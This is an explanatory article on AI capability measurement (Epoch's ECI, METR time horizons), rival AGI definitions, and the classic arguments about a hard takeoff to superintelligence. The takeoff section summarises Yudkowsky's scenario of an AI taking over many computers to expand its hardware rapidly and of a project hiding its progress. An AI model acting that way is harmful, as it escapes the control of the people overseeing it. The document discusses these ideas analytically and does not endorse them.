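# Does AI Progress Imply a Rapid Takeoff to Superintelligence, and Does It Matter Whether a System Counts as AGI?

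## What is being disputed about AGI, takeoff and superintelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly human breadth of ability. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Researchers, company leaders and economists disagree about whether steady progress in AI will lead to a rapid, self-reinforcing rise to superintelligence. They also disagree about whether the term "AGI" helps much in predicting how AI will affect jobs and society.

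People often treat these disputes as one in public debate. They conclude from a new model's test scores that AGI has arrived or is close, then infer that both runaway machine intelligence and mass unemployment will follow. Those two conclusions need different premises, and good evidence for one may be weak evidence for the other.

### The main terms

A *capability* is something an AI system can do when people set it up properly and ask, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Researchers usually measure capabilities with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A typical one is MMLU, an exam from 2020 with questions on subjects from genetics to international law. Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, where random guessing gives 25%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in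 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% by answering correctly, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. Researchers call a benchmark in this state *saturated*. Saturation can come fast. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, Anthropic's models went from below 10% to 88% within months in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

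AGI has no agreed test, and the same system can count as AGI under one definition but not another. Superintelligence is a higher bar, which exceptional ability in a single field does not meet. Chess programs, for example, have outplayed the best human players for decades but are not usually called superintelligent.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. A hard (or fast) takeoff would last days to months, while a slow one would take years and have visible effects along the way. Authors use different cutoffs between the two.

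The mechanism most people have in mind for a hard takeoff is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps make better AI, which then helps make still better AI. Definitions of the term vary so much that two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it has begun. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* defines it as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, which is loose enough to cover a coding assistant that saves each researcher an hour a week. Faster, Please!'s *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has described it as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

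Researchers at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, decided for this reason not to use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. They ask instead how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stay fixed. The broad sense of the term, feedback of any strength, fits well with that approach because it leaves the strength to be measured.

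For work, the distinction that matters is between a *task* and a *job*. A task is one piece of work with a result, such as fixing a bug or reconciling an account. A job is a set of tasks plus whatever connects them, such as knowing the client or noticing that something needs doing before anyone asks. An AI system may be able to do most of the tasks in a job without being able to do the whole job.

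### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Because benchmarks saturate, no single test can compare a model from 2022 with one from 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to make such comparisons possible. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes how the index combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch can work out how hard each benchmark is relative to the others because many models have scores on several of the same ones, even if no model has been tested on all of them.

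The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the original approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current version. Each AI model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

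When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast scores change around that point. Epoch's illustration uses two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The row for a model at 174 is calculated with the same formula.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
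| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Expected score at ECI 174 | about 91% | above 99% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together using only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power. The scale needs two fixed points, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at 150. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to these two models, and a 20-point difference equals the gap between them.

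No point on the scale marks human level. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for humans but hard for AI models, so a single scale cannot rank difficulty for both. A single overall score also hides differences between models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on software engineering.

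Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that temperature does, where one degree Celsius is the same increase anywhere on the scale. A chart that appears to show steady or accelerating progress may therefore partly reflect the scale used. This is a fair objection to reading much into the exact shape of a long trend. It is a weaker objection to inferring a sharp change of pace over a few months, because a gradual distortion of the scale would not easily produce one.

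### How METR measures time horizons

METR's measure has more intuitive units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. For some tasks it uses expert estimates instead. An AI agent, a model that can use tools and work in many steps, then makes six independent attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks. METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape as in the ECI, to predict the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon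 is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve at a stricter success level and is much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts it at about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the first half of 2026. The model also succeeded on some tasks of roughly 16 hours, the upper edge of METR's range at the time.

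People often misread these figures. The hours measure how long a task takes a human, and an agent that succeeds is typically several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

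METR's time-horizon estimates have risen steeply. Timothy Lee lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set and METR had too few harder ones to measure its limit. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

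*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress stayed exponential on tasks with automatically checkable answers, but models' judgment lagged. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

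The time horizon and the ECI show roughly the same rate of progress. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, which is also the doubling time that Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizons among the inputs to the ECI, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be if the two measures were independent.

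Neither measure directly shows what AI can do in a workplace. METR gives several reasons why an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The human times are for someone new to the project, who works more slowly than an experienced employee. The tasks come mostly from software and related fields. They also have unusually clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work. The gap between measured and workplace performance can be large. Using company data, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real research tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after he adjusted it upward.

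### Where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the ECI that month. Epoch had put the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. At that rate, a rise from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 would have reached only about 167 or 168. Fable 5.2 also overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The best models often finish self-contained software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In November 2026, mathematicians working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an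 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by its model Claude, the mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported. The paper gives a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

### Two separate inferences

People draw two different conclusions from a record like this. One, which can be called the *takeoff inference*, is that progress in capability implies acceleration, and that acceleration implies superintelligence.

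The step to acceleration requires AI to speed up AI research enough to outweigh whatever slows research down, such as ideas getting harder to find or a shortage of chips for experiments. A chart showing that AI capabilities are rising, or even rising faster than before, does not establish this. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. It linked the change to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to companies' growing focus on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Human researchers could have produced that acceleration without any help from AI.

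Reaching superintelligence requires the acceleration to last and the gains to spread from programming and other checkable work to nearly all other intellectual work. The METR researchers list ways an acceleration could fade, including a lack of data or computing power and skills that turn out to be specific to AI research. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

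The other conclusion, which can be called the *AGI inference*, is that a system will have large effects on work and society because it is AGI. The inference is appealing because a machine with the breadth of a human being ought to be able to do the work people are paid for. Critics answer that an employer needs to know which tasks the system can do at *acceptable cost*, and cannot learn this from the label. The cost is acceptable if using the AI, with checking and errors included, costs no more than the human alternative. High test scores are not enough to establish this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee.

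Either inference can hold without the other. For example, everyone might agree that a new AI system is AGI, yet a firm of twelve bookkeepers might still employ twelve people a year later, because its clients keep their receipts in shoeboxes and checking the system's entries costs as much as making them by hand. Meanwhile, the same system could speed up research at the company that built it, leading to superintelligence. The takeoff inference would then be right even though the AGI inference was wrong about that year.

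In a different scenario, the system is cheap and reliable, and within a year the firm and its competitors each need only three bookkeepers. But the AI company runs short of chips, its research slows, and ten years later its models are only a little better. The people who expected AGI to transform work were right, even though there was no takeoff.

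## Has AGI already been reached, and why do the definitions disagree?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, qualifies as AGI under some published definitions but not others. The definitions disagree because they measure different things, such as how fast a system learns something new or how much paid work it could take over.

METR's *AGI* quotes an early definition of the term from a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant machines that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. According to Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, about ten years later the researcher Ben Goertzel was using "AGI" as the opposite of "narrow" AI, such as a program that only plays chess.

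### What the definitions require

The most abstract definition comes from Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they treat intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version, which *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) explains, includes every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. The intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

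$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates that environment. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth. There is no general way to compute $K$, so nobody can score a real system exactly. The scale also has no threshold for AGI. Legg and Hutter rejected limits on the resources an agent uses, calling them "superfluous, or wrong", so an agent that needs a power station for each answer can score as high as one that runs on a phone.

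OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI more practically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which work counts, how much of it is "most", or how to check whether a system meets the definition.

In 2023 Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise them in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th, a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Generality is a separate dimension, so DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is a narrow Virtuoso, while the chatbots of 2024 were general but only Emerging. People who say "AGI" without a qualifier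 often mean something like the Competent level. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for instance, uses the term for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and describes current models as not yet general enough.

The levels divide performance into several grades but treat generality as all or nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five grades of generality too. The levels also don't specify which tasks should count. A later Google DeepMind team, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), tried to fill that gap by dividing general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties and proposing a way to evaluate systems on them.

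Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) had already taken a similar approach in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. To make this testable, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up by finding which tests people tend to do well or badly on together. The framework has ten domains worth 10 points each, and each domain contains narrower abilities with their own tasks. For long-term memory storage, for example, a system has to remember the gist of stories and keep applying a user's corrections over time without a reminder. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

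| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the domain scores lets strength in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and no ability to store memories would score 90%, which makes it look closer to a human adult than it is. This can mislead anyone who uses the scores to measure progress, but it doesn't affect the 100% threshold, because reaching it requires full marks in every domain.

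*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that this kind of test takes its domains from earlier psychological theory, so a company can't pass by choosing the ones its model is good at. But the paper also identifies a gap, which is that the tests cover many domains without requiring a system to transfer what it knows to unfamiliar conditions.

François Chollet's definition of intelligence focuses on how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. He did not measure skill alone because, with unlimited training data, a developer can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it hardly generalises. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, follows Chollet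 and, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, defines AGI as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a definition of AGI also affected who could use OpenAI's technology. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its commercial rights to that technology were to end if OpenAI achieved AGI. The charter's wording was too vague for such a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through its versions. In December 2024, The Information reported that under an agreement from the previous year, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

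Profit is a poor measure of general intelligence, since a narrow product can be very profitable while a much more capable system loses money. Profit made more sense as a contract term because it protected the investors' returns, but it also gave both companies a financial interest in how AGI was defined. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) suggests that a threshold like this may reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do.

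The companies later loosened the clause and then dropped it. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft (2025) announced that its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032, even after AGI, but revenue sharing still depended on the panel. Under an amendment OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Decoder both read it as ending the clause.

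### Does GPT-6 Astra qualify?

When Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

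Four of the definitions give these results for the September version of Astra:

| Definition | Does Astra qualify? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's levels | Yes as Emerging AGI; not established as Competent AGI | Chatbots were already Emerging in 2024; no published comparison with skilled adults across most cognitive tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not established, and unlikely | No published score; GPT-5 got 0 out of 10 for long-term memory storage |
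| ARC Prize, after Chollet | Not established | Human-level efficiency, but only in one kind of puzzle |
| OpenAI's charter | No | Uneven scores on work benchmarks; its successor failed a trial of office work |

The best case for calling Astra AGI rests on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle environments. They come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested them on about 500 members of the public before launch, and humans can solve all of them. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when OpenAI's own software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. With that software and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected humans to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency.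 By Chollet's standard, the result is good evidence of intelligence, because Astra could not have worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game from stored skill alone.

ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI. It thinks an AGI should be able to solve the environments with only its own notes. The puzzles also have fixed rules and definite goals, so they test only a small part of "any skill a human can" acquire.

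The evidence on work is less favourable. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. AGI Society lists these among results covering professional work and other practical abilities. These scores alone can't settle the question, because they don't show how well a human professional would do. Hong's trial at Epoch AI comes closer to the charter's meaning. Even GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee.

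The official page for the psychometric definition by Hendrycks and colleagues still lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Astra would probably beat GPT-5's 57%, but to qualify as AGI it would need full marks in long-term memory storage, where both earlier models scored zero.

It's also easy to credit one system with what another has done. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proposed proof, and Astra then helped formalise and check it. AGI Society notes that Astra does not necessarily have abilities that are spread over several systems.

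### Who thinks AGI is here, and who disagrees?

The most detailed recent argument that AGI has arrived appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to computer science, argued that large language models already have general intelligence. They reason that people judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, and should judge machines the same way. Erika Johnson's article for the University of California describes the tiers of evidence they use. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. Models had reached both. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which the four don't require because very few humans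 achieve it.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI to the first large language models. As Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas regards generality and level of ability as separate, so a general system can be bad at most things. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while early language models were barely articulate but could attempt an open-ended range of requests.

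Huang's position is less clear. In March 2026, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start and run a billion-dollar company, he said "I think we've achieved AGI", according to Financial Express' *NVIDIA boss Jensen Huang proclaims humans have already 'achieved AGI'*. In the same conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero per cent. He would apparently accept an AI that makes a small app that becomes an instant success, which is a much lower bar than the charter's.

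Todd, by contrast, goes through the best-known definitions and concludes that none had been met when he wrote, before Astra's release. Models were already superhuman at recalling information and expert at coding tasks that take several hours, but they were still worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, learning from experience over longer than about a week, and dealing with people trying to trick them. The gap in learning on the job is harder to close, but some of his other examples are already out of date. He cites failures at simple web navigation, and Astra now scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

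Two researchers who helped establish the term AGI also think current systems fall short of it. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet first. Chen and his co-authors answer this objection by pointing out that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays just as well as one who took one. Their answer works if AGI is defined by what a system can do, but it is irrelevant if, as Chollet holds, intelligence is how efficiently a system learns.

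Some philosophers reject the focus on behaviour altogether. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin points out that a large enough look-up table could answer every typed question correctly without being intelligent. He argues that what produced an answer is therefore relevant evidence, and that preferring the human case is not mere bias. This is a strong objection to equating intelligence with good output. It matters much less for predictions about work, because a firm could use such a table without settling whether it was thinking.

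### Which humans, and which work?

Critics also doubt that "human level" has a definite meaning. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asked, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" in comments to Information Age about Astra. The comparison could be with the best person at each task, an average person or someone picked at random. Human ability also depends on tools. One reader of Todd's essay observed that a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable again with software.

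Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, puts a related point mathematically. He writes the generality of a system $A$ as its expected performance on a mix of tasks:

$$\mathcal{G}_{\mu}(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\left[\Pi(\tau,A;B)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a task drawn from the mix $\mu$, $\Pi$ is how well the system does on it, and $B$ is its budget of time, computing power and tools. Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of programming tasks and 40% of office errands. If four fifths of the mix is programming, it scores 84%. If four fifths is errands, the same system scores 51%. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI is undefined until someone states the tasks, the measure of performance and the budget.

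This is a good reason to distrust phrases like OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans". It is a weaker reason to distrust definitions that specify which humans they mean. Google DeepMind's researchers chose percentiles of skilled adults, and ARC Prize measured several hundred real people on the same puzzles. Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI in every case. Tests can still be useful without such a procedure. Programmers test software even though the same kind of theorem rules out a procedure that always detects whether a program will ever print a given word.

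Specifying whom an AI is compared with can set a standard that hardly any person meets. No individual outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, because a good accountant is usually a bad surgeon. A brilliant scholar who is deaf would lose points for auditory processing on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Chen and his co-authors therefore complain that people demand more of machines than of each other. Todd replies that beating randomly selected humans isn't very interesting, since employers hire specialists.

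Both sides have a point, but they are answering different questions. It would be odd to judge whether a machine has the general intelligence of a person by using a test that most people fail. But if the question is whether the machine could replace a workforce, it doesn't matter that no individual could. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly distinguish human-level AI from "economy-level" AI. They say their own score measures the former and warn that it doesn't directly predict automation.

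Julian Togelius (2025) argues in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* that definitions based on economic value are flawed because which tasks are economically important depends on the technology people already have. Monks once copied manuscripts by hand, typesetters lost their trade to desktop publishing, and nobody now earns a living by checking spelling. Once machines do a task cheaply, it stops being valuable human work and people find other things to do. The most defensible definition he can think of is a system that can do about 90% of economically important tasks, excluding physical ones, with little instruction and at a speed, cost and quality competitive with an average professional. Taken literally, he argues, this definition means that humanity has already reached AGI several times.

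That last step goes too far, because the printing press took over one kind of work and the definition requires a single system that can do most kinds. Togelius's main point still holds, and he considers two ways to repair the definition. The first is to use the list of tasks as it stood on a set date, say January 2025. He finds this too ephemeral, since AGI would mean something else a year later. But a dated list would at least make a claim of AGI checkable. Statisticians measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods for a similar reason, and they update the basket openly when it gets old. The second is to require that the system also handle every task that becomes valuable later. He is right that this is untestable, because people would have to wait decades for the result.

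### Can an inexact standard still be useful?

Chen and his co-authors concede that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary. They reply that people don't need one to recognise clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. Many useful words work this way. People can use the word "forest", for example, without knowing exactly how many trees make one.

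Todd gives a more practical reason for drawing the line near human level. A system with large gaps in its abilities remains a tool that makes people more productive, whereas one that could do almost everything a person does might be more like extra workers. That could change economic growth and the pace of research in ways earlier technologies did not, so the distinction can matter even if the boundary is fuzzy.

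This defence works best for systems far from the boundary, and current systems are close to it. People can agree on all of Astra's results and still disagree about whether it is AGI, so calling it AGI conveys very little without a definition. Togelius would drop the term for this reason and name the particular abilities instead. Todd also prefers more precise terms where possible, but thinks the concept is worth keeping. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", and others argue on different grounds that AGI status has little practical importance.

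Agreeing on a definition would settle some disputes about AGI, but not all. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a difference of 69 years from the wording alone. But they also find that people with similar training in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

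## Why do some expect a hard takeoff and others a slow one?

Arguments about takeoff, which began decades before language models, often mix up three questions: how fast AI will go from human level to superintelligence, whether the change will be continuous or come in a jump, and whether one project will pull far ahead of the rest. The answers can combine in any way. If a laboratory published a trick that doubled the ability of every AI system, there would be a jump but nobody would gain a lead. A company that improved its models smoothly, but a little faster than its rivals, could dominate after ten years.

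### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument for the explosion takes only a few sentences, and it leaves two steps unstated:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
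2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than humans can.
4. *Unstated:* those machines can design better ones still, and so on.
5. *Unstated:* each improvement makes the next one no harder to find.
6. Machine intelligence will therefore explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good's argument implicitly assumes the process can repeat. But repetition isn't enough. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one 5% better, which designs one 2.5% better, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but the total gain never gets past about 21%. So Good's argument also requires machines to get better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find.

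*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023) disputes this assumption with the example of a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year making widgets. It pays $5 million for a new process that is 3% more efficient. The process saves $300,000 a year, so the company takes more than 16 years to recover the cost. Research does lead to profit that can fund more research, but the feedback is too weak to produce runaway growth. The essay gives other examples of feedback, such as teachers who teach future teachers and chips that run the software for designing better chips.

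These cases are good evidence that feedback alone doesn't produce an explosion. They are weaker evidence about AI that can do all the work of AI research, because human engineers still do most of the thinking even with a faster chip. I. J. Good also gave no timescale, and if each machine took two years to build, even an explosion would start slowly.

### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden jump

In late 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff on their shared blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else.

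Yudkowsky argues that, in the past, whatever produced improvements stayed largely fixed. Natural selection kept working the same way after it produced brains, and people still think with much the same brain as the first farmers, despite all the science and technology humans have produced. An AI that could redesign itself would break this pattern because it would also get better at making improvements. In *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he compares this to the difference between collecting a constant income from a bond and reinvesting that income in more bonds.

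He concluded that such a loop would either stall quickly or accelerate sharply. He thought a gradual rise was unlikely because it would require diminishing returns of just the right strength. He also expected several one-off gains. An AI might rent or take over many computers and expand to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. By comparison, our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold. Another jump might come when the AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite a textbook on it.

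Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the growth rate in his equation can take any value, so nothing makes a moderate rate especially unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that the speeds humans find moderate are a narrow band of the possible speeds. One reader answered that AI would start out tied to human speeds, since people would do the early work of improving it and would make its parts. This second objection is stronger because it gives a reason for the process to begin within the narrow band, but it doesn't show that the process would stay there once AI did most of the work.

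### Hanson's reply

Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team gave the public its first look at a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had seen what computers could do long before most people, yet his team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

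Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools improved only a small part of what his team did. Copy and paste, for example, saves typing but doesn't help anyone think of a good argument. If something that accounts for 5% of a team's performance gets 50% better, the team gets 2.5% better. If it accounts for half, the team gets 25% better and has much more to put into the next round of improvements.

That explains why Engelbart's loop was weak, but not how a small AI project could do without everyone else's insights. Here the two men disagreed about what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, the general design of a mind, which a few deep insights could improve enormously. Hanson thought it was mostly content, a vast stock of particular knowledge and skills that no single team could quickly collect. He expected innovations to come from many firms that trade with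 and copy one another.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project could pull ahead of the whole world, and less about speed. Hanson thought the next great economic transition might bring growth far faster than today's, and Yudkowsky described him as expecting the economy to double in about a month. Yudkowsky wrote that a foom lasting two years would still support his own argument. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that a project could keep a secret for two years.

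According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky gave more than 10%. Someone could accept Hanson's arguments against this scenario and still think that even a 1% chance deserved some attention, and Hanson himself approved of people working on it.

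### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the dispute a simple form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

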